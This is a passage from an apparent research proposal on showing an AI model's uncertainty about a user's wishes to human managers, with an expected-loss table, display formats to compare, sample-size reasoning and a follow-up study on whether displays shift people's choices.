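| Chance of archive | Chance of drafts only | Chance of everything | Best action for the manager | Average loss |
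|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15% | 5% | Archive | 2.25 |
| 10% | 85% | 5% | Delete the drafts | 2.75 |
| 30% | 30% | 40% | Ask | 6 |

A manager who ignores the display does best by always asking, and loses 6 points a round. A manager who uses it perfectly loses 3.67 on average, so the display can reduce the loss by up to 2.33 points a round. The last belief also shows which managers act only on the most likely wish, because they would delete everything and lose 30 points on average.

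Within each group, some people would see only the assistant's plan. Others would also see percentages, a probability word with or without its range, ten pictures, or a sentence naming the unclear point. The researcher would record what people think the assistant believes, and their scores for understanding, decisions, telling right cases from wrong ones, and effort. The weather crew could give up 6 points for a reliable sensor reading, which takes the place of asking.

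If the argument is sound, managers and road crews should misread the same formats in the same way and benefit from the same ones. Owners should gain little from seeing anything beyond the plan, since they already know whether it is right. That would fit the robot experiment, in which showing the full scores worked no better than showing the top guess. If managers read "probably" correctly but road crews took it to mean something closer to 50%, the third premise would be false for that format. Testing whether the gap between two formats differs between two groups takes about twice as many people per group as measuring the gap within one group, so a study of 25 people wouldn't be enough.

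A study that assigns participants their wishes can't show whether a display changes what people want. That would require a second study, about people's own files. Participants would say what they want, and a week later they would see a display that favours an option picked at random. They would choose then, and again after another week. A group that saw no display would show how often people change their minds anyway. If the others moved towards whichever option the display favoured, the display would have caused the shift, and the final choice would show whether it lasted.
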